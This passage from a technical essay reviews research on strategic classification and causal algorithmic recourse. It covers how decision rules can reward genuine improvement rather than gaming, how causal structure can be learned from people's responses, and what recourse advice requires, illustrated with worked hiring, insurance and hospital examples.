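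In other cases a wrong guess does harm. Suppose an employer has complete records of practice, stress and skill, and

$$\text{skill} = \text{practice} - 4 \times \text{stress} + U_Y$$

Applicants who practise more are also more stressed. The employer doesn't know whether stressed people practise more or practice makes people stressed.

| | Stress leads to practice | Practice leads to stress |
|---|---|---|
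| Equation for stress | Noise with variance 1 | Half of practice, plus noise with variance 0.5 |
| Equation for practice | Stress, plus noise with variance 1 | Noise with variance 2 |
| Effect of one more unit of practice on skill | $+1$ | $1 - 4 \times 0.5 = -1$ |

With independent normal noise, the two models produce the same records. If applicants can change only practice, any classifier that raises average skill in one model lowers it by the same amount in the other. Improvement is possible in both models, so the solver never has to report failure, but choosing the right classifier requires knowing whether practice causes stress or stress causes practice.

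### Stronger and weaker readings of the theorem

Other researchers often describe the theorem as stronger than it is. Podimata, for example, credits Miller and colleagues with observing that designing good decision rules is "equivalent" to identifying the causal model. Miller and colleagues prove only that a general method for designing such rules would reveal the directions of the arrows in the causal graph. Knowing those directions isn't enough to design good rules, because the graph alone doesn't contain the signs or sizes of the effects.

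Efthymiou and colleagues found that even a decision-maker who knows these effects may have trouble finding a good classifier when several features are desirable. Their goal is more demanding than $I(f) > 0$, but it is often what a decision-maker wants.

The theorem says that choosing a classifier that rewards improvement requires causal knowledge. In the proof, the agents who respond to the classifier consider only the classifier and the cost of each change. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) misreads the theorem as a result about these agents, and concludes that any agent who adapts strategically is performing causal modelling.

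Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se". They see no fundamental barrier to causal modelling except the familiar one that observational data may fit several causal graphs. An experiment or reliable background knowledge can overcome that barrier.

### Finding good rules without the graph

A decision-maker can also try out several rules and observe the results, which the solver in the theorem can't do. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, use this to get around the theorem. Their algorithm finds a rule, within a class of linear rules, that comes close to maximising people's average outcome. It does so without knowing how actions affect features or how many features are hidden.

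One of their examples shows why observing results can be more useful than knowing which features are causes. A car insurer wants its customers to have fewer accidents. Owning a car does not itself affect safety, but customers who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it. Knowing how to ride a motorcycle makes people slightly safer drivers, but learning to ride also makes them more reckless.

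With Shavit and colleagues' numbers, a rule that rewards car ownership improves the average outcome by 2, while a rule that rewards motorcycle licences worsens it by 1. An insurer who rewarded only causes would choose the licence, but one who tried both rules on separate groups of customers would choose car ownership without having to know why that rule works.

Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for models in which all equations are linear and the cost of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change. Each agent then puts its whole budget into raising or lowering a single feature, so there are only $2k$ possible responses when $k$ features can be changed. The decision-maker can find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and improvement by deploying at most $2n$ rules, where $n$ is the number of features.

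This works even when the responses don't reveal the graph. For example, if applicants can't change their family's wealth or their degree, the employer never sees what happens when either changes. Yan and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge is "sufficient, but not necessary" for finding the best trade-offs.

"Causal knowledge" here means knowledge of the graph. The employer still learns how each response changes average skill, which is a causal effect and the part of the causal model that $I(f)$ depends on. The employer also relies on the applicants' knowledge, because applicants in this model know the whole graph and use it to choose their responses.

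## Learning causal structure from people's responses

An employer who tries several rules can learn about the causal graph as well as the rules. If rewarding practice also raises skill, that is evidence that the arrow between them points from practice to skill.

These experiments are indirect, because the employer can only offer a reward and let applicants choose what to change. Yan and colleagues point out that the employer can't see which features applicants changed directly and which changed as a result. Applicants' responses can also create correlations that weren't in the original records.

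### Rewarding one feature at a time

Yan and colleagues' first algorithm starts with the skeleton of the causal graph and data from before anyone responded. The employer then deploys one rule per feature, each rewarding only that feature, and records everyone's features and outcomes after they respond.

Take the chain X → Y → Z of practice, skill and score, with unit effects and standard normal noise. The original records are equally consistent with X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. Suppose applicants gain 1 per point of reward, pay $(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)/2$ for their changes, and take downstream effects into account. The average changes are then:

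| Rule | Practice | Skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward practice | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Reward score | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The employer checks whether each rule changes the relationship between the rewarded feature and the variables linked to it. In the original records, applicants with practice $x$ have an average skill of $x$. When the employer rewards practice, each applicant's practice and skill rise by 1. Applicants who now have practice $x$ used to have practice $x - 1$ and average skill $x - 1$, so their average skill is now $(x - 1) + 1 = x$. If skill caused practice instead, applicants would practise more without becoming more skilled, and average skill at practice $x$ would fall to $x - 1$. Because it stays at $x$, the arrow runs from practice to skill.

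Average skill among people with score $z$ was originally $\tfrac{2}{3}z$. When the employer rewards the score, this average becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}(z - 2) + 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}z - \tfrac{1}{3}$. Because the relationship has shifted, the score doesn't cause skill, so the arrow must run from skill to score.

In larger graphs, the algorithm works from causes to effects. At each step, it looks for a feature whose relationship with every variable still linked to it stays the same when that feature is rewarded, holding fixed any ancestors already found. All the remaining arrows at that feature must point away from it. If no feature passes this test, the outcome is next in the causal order. Working out the whole graph takes $n$ rules for $n$ features.

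Our chain needs only one. Once we know that practice causes skill, we can infer that skill causes score. If score caused skill instead, practice and score would be independent in the original records, and they aren't. Yan and colleagues mention that logical rules like this could speed up the search.

The algorithm assumes no hidden common causes. It also assumes that each feature has a separate cost and that very small changes cost almost nothing, as with squared costs. These cost assumptions guarantee that people directly change whichever feature the employer rewards. The employer can find the graph without knowing the exact costs.

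A form of faithfulness is also necessary, because a shift in one variable can hide a shift in another. Suppose direct changes to the score cost twice as much, so that applicants rewarded for their score add only half a point to it directly. Skill rises by 1 and the score by 1.5, and average skill at $z$ becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}(z - 1.5) + 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}z$, the same as before. The algorithm would then identify the score as a cause of skill. Yan and colleagues argue that such coincidences have probability zero when costs vary independently. But their results assume unlimited data, and with a limited number of applicants a near-coincidence would be hard to distinguish from an exact one.

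Finally, applicants have to know the graph. Suppose a scholarship pays for practice, but applicants wrongly believe that practising helps them win the scholarship. When the employer rewards the scholarship, applicants add one unit to each. The scholarship rises by 1, but practice rises by 2 because the scholarship pays for an extra unit. This changes the relationship between the two, so the scholarship fails the test. Practice fails too, since rewarding it doesn't affect the scholarship. With both eliminated, the algorithm would place skill first, as a cause of practice. Yan and colleagues leave to future work the case where neither side knows the graph.

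### When people don't change the rewarded feature

When the effort a change takes is proportional to its size, people may not change the rewarded feature directly. In the earlier example, a unit of skill adds 1.1 points to the score and applicants have a budget of one unit. If the employer rewards the score, everyone practises instead of changing the score directly, so the employer never learns what a direct change does.

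A second algorithm avoids this problem by rewarding only the part of a feature that its causes don't explain. In this example, the employer deploys $f = z - 1.1x$. A unit of practice raises the score by 1.1, but the $-1.1x$ term cancels the gain, so applicants earn nothing by practicing and change the score directly instead. Average practice and skill stay the same, which shows that the score causes neither. The employer then rewards practice and sees skill rise too, so practice causes skill.

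Since the employer doesn't know a feature's causes in advance, the algorithm first treats every variable still linked to it as a cause. If only that feature's average changes, those variables are its causes. If other averages change too, the algorithm tries a different feature. Failed attempts can bring the total to $n(n-1)/2$ rules, counting the outcome as one of the $n$ variables. The method assumes additive noise, that people can change every feature, and that effects on a variable's average don't exactly cancel.

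The test score's only neighbour in the graph is skill, so the rule should subtract the score predicted from skill. This step is impractical as written because the employer can't see skill when it scores applicants. Predicting the score from practice works equally well in this example, but a decision-maker won't always have a suitable substitute.

### Finding every response without the graph

A third algorithm finds every possible response. As described earlier, this lets a decision-maker find the best trade-offs without the graph when the equations are linear and the costs are proportional.

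The employer deploys each rule and its opposite. In the same example, rewarding high scores makes everyone practise one unit more, and rewarding low scores makes everyone practise one unit less. The midpoint of the two results is what the averages would be if no one responded. Subtracting it from the results under the first rule shows that rewarding high scores adds 1 to average practice, 1.1 to the average score and 1 to average skill.

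The employer then chooses a rule under which that response does not benefit applicants, so that a different one benefits them most. The rule is again $z - 1.1x$, and it leads applicants to change the score directly, which does not improve their skill. After four rules, the employer has seen every possible response.

For each possible response, the algorithm finds the most accurate rule under which people gain most from that response. It then discards any rule that another beats on both accuracy and improvement. This method works only if everyone faces the same costs, because it assumes each rule produces a single response.

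### Better outcomes, accurate predictions or true coefficients

Shavit and colleagues separate three aims a decision-maker might have: improving outcomes, predicting accurately, and recovering the true coefficients, which are each feature's effect on the outcome. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise, action costs are quadratic, and a single action can change several features, including hidden ones.

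The aims can conflict. In the earlier car insurance example, a motorcycle licence has a positive true coefficient, but rewarding it makes outcomes worse. In the same example, minivan drivers are often parents who drive carefully, so using minivan ownership makes predictions more accurate, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone safer.

To find the rule that most improves outcomes, the insurer first observes average outcomes with no rule, then rewards each visible feature in turn. This gives the effects we saw earlier, +2 for car ownership and −1 for motorcycle licences, and an effect of 0 for minivans. Because the model is linear, the effect of any other rule is a weighted sum of these numbers. If the squared weights can sum to at most 1, the best weights are proportional to the measured effects, which gives 0.89 on car ownership and −0.45 on licences. This rule improves outcomes by 2.24,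 compared with 2 from rewarding car ownership alone.

The calculation assumes linearity even where it is implausible. The negative weight on licences helps only if customers can unlearn how to ride and become more careful as a result. If they can't, the combined rule achieves only 1.79, and the insurer would do better to reward car ownership alone.

**Accurate predictions.** The most accurate rule has to fit both the original differences between people and the effects of their responses. Take the model in which wealth pays for practice, where the original records give practice a weight of 1.5 but a unit of practice adds only 1 to skill. Suppose half of the applicants respond, each adding as many units of practice as the weight $w$. With the best constant term, the mean squared error is

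$$0.5 + 2(w - 1.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}w^2(w - 1)^2$$

The first squared term is smallest when the weight is 1.5, and the last term is zero when the weight equals the true effect, 1. The most accurate weight is between these, at about 1.38.

A decision-maker who doesn't know this formula can search for the minimum by trying different rules. Shavit and colleagues prove that the search succeeds in a reasonable number of rounds if the rule fitted to the original records overestimates the effect of responses, as it does here. If that rule underestimates the effect, the search may stop at a weight that is only locally best.

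To estimate the true coefficients, the decision-maker must observe every feature that affects the outcome. Even then, estimation may be difficult because some features may rarely vary separately. The decision-maker rewards each feature in turn to learn which ones move together, chooses the rule that should produce the most informative data, and fits an ordinary regression to the responses.

### How gaming can reveal which features matter

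*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner may not need to design experiments. People arrive over time, see the current model and change their features to raise their predicted score. As Shavit and colleagues describe the result, a learner who keeps refitting a least-squares regression to new data eventually recovers the true coefficients, provided the learner chooses in a particular way between rules that fit equally well.

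For example, suppose a college gives students one certificate for each unit of practice, and skill depends only on practice. In the original records, certificates and practice are always equal, so a regression can't separate their effects, and the employer gives each half of the weight. Applicants then find that they can buy certificates, and each buys one, which doesn't change their skill. In the old and new records combined, certificates and practice are no longer always equal, so the next regression will give all the weight to practice.

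The employer needs the older records for this. If everyone buys exactly one certificate, certificates always equal practice plus one in the new records, so those records alone can't separate the two features. The last step of Shavit and colleagues' method for recovering coefficients has the same problem. It uses data from a single rule, so if everyone responds to that rule in the same way, the regression can't distinguish their response from an unknown constant term.

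Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. In the model where wealth pays for practice, comparing applicants who face the same rule gives an estimate of 1.5 for the effect of practice on skill. Comparing average practice and skill between rules gives the correct effect of 1, because changing the rule doesn't change anyone's wealth. A regression on the combined records mixes the two comparisons.

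### The published rule as an instrument

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) uses only the comparison between rules. Its example is a university that admits applicants throughout the year. An applicant's background affects their grades and test scores, how much these improve with effort, and how well they later do at university. The university records the rule each applicant faced, their features and their eventual outcome.

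The published rule serves as an instrument if it meets three conditions:

- It changes the recorded features.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It is independent of applicants' backgrounds, which the university can ensure by choosing rules at random.

Suppose an employer increases the reward for practice. Applicants practise 2 more units on average, and their average skill rises by 1. If the three conditions hold, a unit of practice adds $1/2 = 0.5$ to skill.

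*Two-stage least squares* extends this to many rules and features. One regression estimates how the rule's weights affect the features, giving a matrix $\hat\Omega$. Another estimates how the weights affect the outcome, giving a list $\hat\lambda$. The estimated effects of the features on the outcome are $\hat\Omega^{-1}\hat\lambda$. With one feature, this is the division above. The matrix has an inverse only if applicants respond in enough different ways to separate the features.

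The estimate is wrong if the response also changes a hidden cause of skill. Suppose applicants who practise more also start reading about the job, which the employer doesn't record, and the reading adds 0.6 to their average skill. Practice still rises by 2, but skill now rises by 1.6, so the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.5. If they instead slept less to practise, and this lowered their skill by 0.4, the estimate would be 0.3. Collecting more data wouldn't correct either error, because the rule also affects skill through reading or sleep, not only through recorded practice.

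Shavit and colleagues' model allows this kind of response, so Harris and colleagues conclude that the rule isn't a valid instrument in that model. They think their own model suits university admissions, where applicants can't easily change their socioeconomic background, and that Shavit and colleagues' model suits car insurance, where customers can start driving more carefully.

An employer who only wants to know how the reward affects skill has less need to know which model is right. 0.8 is the wrong figure for the effect of practice, but the same increase in the reward would still raise average skill by 1.6. An employer who planned to give out free practice materials would need the correct figure, 0.5, because the materials might not lead anyone to read about the job.

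The method also assumes that practice has the same effect on everyone. Suppose half of the applicants add 3 units of practice and gain 0.2 skill per unit, while the other half add 1 unit and gain 1.4 skill per unit. Average practice again rises by 2 and average skill by 1, so the estimate is 0.5. The average effect per unit is actually 0.8, but the estimate gives more weight to people who add more practice.

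An employer can apply the method to old records if its rules have changed over time, but only if the changes were unrelated to who was applying. The third condition fails if the employer started rewarding practice in a year when applicants were unusually wealthy. It also fails if a new rule attracts different people.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on a partly simulated dataset based on 1,000 students' SAT scores, high school grades and college grades. They created advantaged and disadvantaged applicants, who differed in their starting features, later grades and the effort they needed to improve. They built the data so that each point of high school grade average added 0.5 to the college average, and SAT scores had no effect on it.

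Over 5,000 rounds, ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised the college average by about 0.05. Two-stage least squares converged to the true effects, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ applicants. The simulated applicants satisfied all three conditions, so the test doesn't show whether a real admissions rule would satisfy them. The researchers had set the SAT's effect to zero in the simulation, so the results aren't evidence about its real effect either.

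### The cost to the people scored

Testing these rules can harm the people who respond to them. To find every possible response, the employer rewarded low scores, and everyone practised less and lost a unit of skill. When the car insurer rewarded motorcycle licences, its customers became more dangerous drivers. A decision-maker who already knew that these rules did harm would not need to test them.

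Shavit and colleagues say that their algorithms also make decisions substantially less accurate in the short term, during the search, and that they make the most sense when outcomes arrive quickly. A lender may soon learn whether borrowers are making their payments, but an employer may wait years to find out how good its staff are.

The employer also has to observe the outcome for everyone it scores. But it sees how well people do the job only if it hires them, and the people it hires under one rule may differ from those it hires under another. To avoid this problem, it might have to hire some people it would normally reject.

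Testing several rules at once on separate groups saves time, but identical applicants in different groups may get different decisions. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest using small random variations around a reasonable rule. Shavit and colleagues' method for improving outcomes can also work with variations around an existing rule.

Smaller variations harm each person less but can do more harm overall, because measuring their effects takes more people. If the insurer rewards motorcycle licences a tenth as strongly, each customer's outcome falls by 0.1 instead of 1. But the effect is also a tenth as large relative to the noise, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many customers. The total harm is therefore about $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ times as large.

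Under the same rule, some people can benefit more than others from features that don't affect the outcome. Harris and colleagues regard two people as similar if they have the same causal features and the same ability to improve them. They prove that a rule using the true coefficients treats similar people similarly, but other rules may not. Suppose two applicants are equally able to practise, but only one has access to leaked questions, which let her add 2 points to her score per unit of effort. With quadratic effort costs and a weight of 0.5 on the score, she puts one unit of effort into the leaked questions and raises her prediction by 1. With a weight of 1, the gap between the two applicants' predictions grows to 4. The employer may have to use rules like these while it is still learning which features matter.

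Yan and colleagues compared two ways of searching for the best rule in a simulation. They generated 30 random chain graphs of each size, with linear effects and squared costs. One method rewarded each feature in turn to learn the graph. The other, a form of Bayesian optimisation, searched for the best rule directly, using the results of earlier rules. Learning the graph produced a small fraction of the other method's total prediction error and did less total harm to outcomes. Yan and colleagues leave open whether rewarding one feature at a time is the least harmful way to learn a graph.

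## Recommendations that improve the outcome or only the prediction

In the models so far, people choose their own responses. A decision-maker can instead offer recourse, which means advising rejected people on what to change. This makes the decision-maker partly responsible for any gaming that results. No employer would advise an applicant to get the questions in advance, but software that searches for the easiest way to be accepted might recommend it.

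### Advice that aims at acceptance

Many early methods looked for the most similar set of features that the classifier would accept, and told the rejected person to match it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this ignores the effects of one feature on another. In their example, a lender approves a borrower if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{bank balance} \ge 225{,}000$$

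A borrower with a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$25,000 does not qualify for a loan. The older methods would recommend raising her salary to \$100,000 or her balance to \$30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of \$10,000 would also add \$3,000 to her balance, and the two increases together would qualify her.

Karimi and colleagues therefore treat advice as an intervention $a$ in a structural causal model, and look for the cheapest one that works:

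$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(v_a) = \text{accept}$$

where $v_a$ is the list of features that the model predicts for this person after the intervention. They tested this on 50 people from a German credit dataset. Advice that ignored causal effects cost 39% more on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another.

These figures don't measure repayment, because the condition doesn't include the true outcome. Karimi and colleagues mention that a borrower could raise her bank balance by borrowing from her family. With \$5,000 from her parents, she would qualify for the loan, as the causal model correctly predicts. But she would also owe her parents \$5,000, so she is probably no more able to repay the bank.

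A correct causal model is therefore not enough to exclude gaming. For example, the applicant with average practice and a score of 2 needs a score of 3. The three-equation model correctly predicts that she will reach it if she practises one more unit or gets the questions in advance. The search compares only the costs of these actions, so it recommends getting the questions if that has the lower cost. The same equations imply that the questions won't raise her skill, but the search doesn't use that fact.

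The method does let an adviser rule out some actions. For example, the adviser can mark a credit score as something that changes when its causes change but that people can't change directly. Marking the test score this way would rule out using the leaked questions, but the label would be wrong, because people can use those questions to change the score directly.

### Requiring a good outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, put the outcome into the condition instead. The outcome $Y$ is now 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the adviser solves

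$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma(a) \ge \bar\gamma$$

where $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of a good outcome after the action and $\bar\gamma$ is a chosen target, such as 90%. Only ancestors of the outcome can affect it, so the search can ignore all other features. Unlike $I(f)$, $\gamma(a)$ measures where a person ends up and not how much they gain.

There are two versions of this probability:

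$$\gamma^{\text{ind}}(a) = P(Y_a = 1 \mid v), \qquad \gamma^{\text{sub}}(a) = P(Y_a = 1 \mid v_G)$$

The individual version uses everything the adviser knows about the person before the action. It is a counterfactual, so it requires all the equations, including the one for the outcome. The subgroup version uses only $v_G$, the features that the action can't affect. It requires the causal graph and the absence of hidden common causes, and the adviser can estimate the rest from data.

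The subgroup version has to leave out features that the action affects because, without the equations, an adviser can only select people by their features *after* the action. In the earlier example, applicants who score 2 after an extra unit of practice are less able than those who scored 2 without it. Features that the action can't affect are the same before and after, so they don't cause this problem.

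Suppose the target is 90% and an applicant is qualified if their skill is at least 1.5. In the three-equation model, practice affects the score and there are no other features, so the subgroup is the whole population. The table shows the advice for two rejected applicants with average practice, and each one's real chance of being qualified if they follow it.

| Applicant | Version | Extra practice advised | Real chance of being qualified |
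|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2 | Individual | 1.41 | 90% |
| Score 2 | Subgroup | 2.78 | 99.9% |
| Score −2 | Individual | 3.41 | 90% |
| Score −2 | Subgroup | 2.78 | 65% |

The subgroup version recommends too much practice for the stronger applicant and too little for the weaker one. These figures assume that each applicant's noise stays the same after practising. If both drew new noise instead, the subgroup version would give each a 90% chance.

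### How improvement can guarantee acceptance

König and colleagues deliberately leave acceptance out of the condition. Requiring it would be redundant if the classifier accepts everyone who improves. Otherwise, it would deny people a route to improvement because of the classifier's weaknesses. They prefer to make sure the classifier accepts people who improve.

The existing classifier can be used to calculate the subgroup version under three conditions. It must give correct probabilities for people who haven't responded, there must be no hidden common causes, and people's new features must also have occurred in the old data. Changing a cause then doesn't change the relationship between features and outcome, so the average predicted probability in the subgroup after the action equals $\gamma^{\text{sub}}(a)$.

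The individual version needs a new predictor, which also uses the person's old features and the action they took. Suppose skill is practice plus either 0 or 1, and the score is skill plus either 0 or 1, with a maximum score of 2. An applicant with no practice scores 2, so she must have gained a point at both steps. If she now does one unit of practice, her skill rises to 2 and her score stays at 2. Someone who sees only her new features can't tell whether her skill is 1 or 2, but an employer who kept her first application can. (König and colleagues say that the new features make 1 and 2 equally likely. In fact, if 0 and 1 are equally likely at each step, the probability of 2 is two thirds.)

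With a suitable predictor, a guarantee about acceptance follows from simple arithmetic. Let $t$ be the probability above which the classifier accepts people, and $\eta$ the chance of acceptance after the action. The average prediction is $\gamma$. Predictions are at most 1 for people the classifier accepts and at most $t$ for people it rejects, so

$$\gamma \le \eta + (1 - \eta)\,t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

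If $t = 0.5$, a 95% chance of a good outcome guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while a 75% chance guarantees only that acceptance is at least 50% likely.

### Results with a known causal model

König and colleagues tested both kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of 10 runs. In the first dataset, all three features cause the outcome. In the second, one feature is an effect of the outcome. The third is used to predict programmers' skill from their experience, degree and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the fourth to predict whether people are free of Covid. The table shows the individual versions of the advice with a target of 95%. The "after refit" column shows acceptance by similar classifiers fitted to the same data.

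| Data | Advice aims at | Good outcome | Accepted | Accepted after refit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All causes | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One effect | Acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| One effect | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmers | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
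| Covid | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

For programmers, the advice aimed at acceptance was always to improve their GitHub profile, for example by adding contributions, and none of the programmers became qualified. When every feature causes the outcome, gaming is impossible, but only 49% had a good outcome because the advice was to change features only enough to bring the predicted probability just above 50%.

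About two thirds or more of the people who followed advice aimed at acceptance were still accepted by other classifiers, and in the Covid data almost all were. König and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that other classifiers are unlikely to accept people who follow such advice.

The subgroup version missed its targets on the Covid data, reaching 61% instead of 75% and 90% instead of 95%. As with the applicant with a score of −2, this happened because rejected people tend to start out worse than the rest of their subgroup.

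The method used the correct causal model in every test, so the results don't show how well it works with a wrong one. The researchers also chose the costs themselves. They set a unit of experience at 5 and an extra GitHub contribution at 0.0001, so the roughly hundredfold gap between the two programmer rows isn't evidence about real programmers.

### Restricting the advice or changing the classifier

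The usual way to discourage gaming is to change the classifier, for example by giving less weight to the test score, but this makes predictions less accurate. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) suggests letting the classifier use any feature that improves its predictions and instead restricting which changes people are advised to make. An insurer could still use minivan ownership to predict accidents, but it wouldn't advise anyone to buy a minivan.

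They propose two restrictions that closely match the two definitions of improvement. *Meaningful* recourse must change the prediction and raise the true outcome above the threshold. *Effective* recourse must change the prediction by acting only on causes of the outcome.

Meaningful recourse requires all the equations, and the 2021 paper also assumes that the features fully determine the outcome. Effective recourse doesn't require the outcome's equation. König and colleagues prove that effective recourse changes the prediction and the outcome together if the classifier is always correct, even after people change the causes. If the classifier makes some mistakes but stays equally reliable after such changes, the advice is as likely to work as the classifier is to be right. If the classifier becomes less reliable, effective recourse could recommend a third unit of practice when only two help.

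Restricting the advice keeps the classifier accurate only if people follow it. An applicant who knows that the employer still rewards the score may get the questions anyway, especially if practising takes much more effort. Changing the classifier changes the incentives for everyone, including people who never ask for advice.

An applicant who follows good advice may still be rejected if places are limited. An employer with ten jobs, for example, may have to raise its threshold as more applicants improve. König and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

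Advice that games the classifier can also make it less accurate. The 2022 paper gives the example of a hospital that admits only visitors it predicts to be free of Covid. The classifier admits everyone without symptoms, so the easiest advice for rejected visitors to follow is to suppress their symptoms, for example with cough drops. The classifier is correct for 95% of these visitors before they follow the advice and only 5% afterwards.

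If the hospital then retrains the classifier on old and new data together, it will reject everyone who isn't vaccinated. By my calculation from the example's equations, 87% of the visitors who received the advice are unvaccinated, so following it no longer gets them admitted. A hospital that promised to honour its advice would have to keep admitting people it knows are probably infected.

### Retraining after people follow the advice

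Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a decision-maker who retrains repeatedly as people follow its advice. The outcome is a number, the prediction is a weighted sum of features $w \cdot v$, and all causal effects are linear. The advice maximises the predicted outcome minus the cost of the action:

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; w \cdot (v + G_x^\top a) - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\, a^\top C a \;=\; \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

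Here $G_x$ is the matrix that adds up effects along paths, $C$ contains the costs, and a larger $\kappa$ lowers the cost of every change. Setting the marginal gain from each change equal to its marginal cost gives the closed form.

This advice can include gaming, because the true outcome doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the employer gives practice and the score a weight of 0.5 each, costs are squared, and $\kappa = 2$. A unit of practice adds 1 to the prediction, half of it through the score, and raising the score directly by one point adds 0.5. The advice is to practise one more unit and also raise the score directly by half a point. The prediction rises by 1.25 and skill by only 1.

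A classifier is *stable* if retraining it on data from people who followed its advice gives the same classifier again. Avasarala and colleagues prove that, with enough data and some technical conditions, repeated retraining gets close to a stable classifier if

$$\kappa < \frac{m}{L\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \lVert C^{-1}\rVert\, \lVert G_x\rVert \left(\lVert G_x\rVert + \lVert G_y\rVert\right)$$

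Here $G_y$ lists the effect of each action on the outcome, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The constant $m$ measures how sharply the prediction error rises around its minimum, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the error can change. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge if people respond only a little.

This condition is much stricter than necessary. In the experiments, it guaranteed convergence only for $\kappa$ below about $10^{-8}$. On simulated loan data with seven features, full retraining converged for small values of $\kappa$ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, reduced to six features, it converged within a few rounds for every $\kappa$ tested. The stable classifier also had a lower prediction error after people responded than one trained only on the original data,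 and this advantage grew with $\kappa$.

These results don't establish Avasarala and colleagues' conclusion that their approach reduces incentives to game. The researchers measure prediction error, not the change in people's true outcomes. They also estimate the effects of features on the outcome by regression, which in the hiring example would treat each leaked point as adding half a unit of skill. For the Taiwan data, the "outcome" is a probability fitted from the same six features, so it can't show whether changing a feature would affect repayment.

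Retraining may not discourage gaming at all in this model. The advice is the same for everyone, so everyone's features and outcomes shift by the same amounts. If the predictor had a constant term, retraining with squared error would change only that constant, so the weights and the advice based on them would stay the same.

Avasarala and colleagues' predictor has no constant term, so the weights have to change. In the hiring example, they settle at about 0.42 for practice and 0.47 for the score. The advice is then to practise 0.89 units and raise the score directly by 0.47 points. Gaming falls slightly, but the gain in skill falls by more.

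### What the adviser has to know

People who receive advice don't need to know the causal graph, unlike the agents in some earlier models. The adviser needs to know more:

| Method | Causal knowledge the adviser needs |
|---|---|
| Cheapest acceptance (Karimi and colleagues) | All equations linking the features |
| Meaningful recourse (König and colleagues, 2021) | All equations, including the outcome's |
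| Effective recourse (König and colleagues, 2021) | The graph, including the outcome |
| Improvement, individual (König and colleagues, 2022) | All equations, including the outcome's |
| Improvement, subgroup (König and colleagues, 2022) | The graph, with no hidden common causes |
| Advice with retraining (Avasarala and colleagues) | All linear effects on features and on the outcome |

In the last method, giving advice requires knowing only the effects on features. The algorithm uses the effects on the outcome to simulate people's responses, so a lender that waited for real outcomes could retrain without knowing those effects.

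An adviser whose causal model has a reversed arrow can recommend gaming and label it improvement. Suppose that, in the earlier software company example, skill leads people to contribute to open-source projects, but the adviser's model assumes that contributing makes people skilled. The adviser will tell a non-contributor that contributing will raise her chance of being skilled from 20% to 80%. If she contributes, a classifier trained on the old data will accept her, which seems to confirm the advice, but her chance of being skilled will still be 20%. The company will discover the mistake only when it sees how well she does the job.

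The individual version can also go wrong when the graph is right. In the hospital example, 9% of unvaccinated people and 91% of vaccinated people are free of Covid. At least two sets of equations fit these figures:

- Vaccination protects 91% of people, and the other 9% are free of Covid only if they *aren't* vaccinated. This is the version that König and colleagues use.
- Vaccination protects 82% of people, 9% are free of Covid either way, and 9% are infected either way.

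No records or experiments can distinguish between the two versions. For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the first version gives a 99.5% chance of being free of Covid after vaccination, and the second gives about 90%. The subgroup version gives 91% in both cases.

The same problem affects promises of acceptance. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that an adviser generally can't guarantee acceptance without the true equations, however much data it has, unless the features to be changed have no effects on other features. They suggest averaging over many possible equations and requiring a safety margin, or using the average effect in a subgroup. In their experiments on simulated loan data, advice based on a single best guess at the equations often failed or required larger changes than necessary.

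The exception in the proof favours gaming. In the hiring graph, the test score doesn't affect other features, so an adviser can guarantee that raising it directly to 3 will get an applicant accepted, but can't guarantee the same for practice without knowing exactly how practice affects the score. An adviser that recommends only changes that guarantee acceptance will therefore tend to recommend changing features at the end of the causal graph, which are often proxies.
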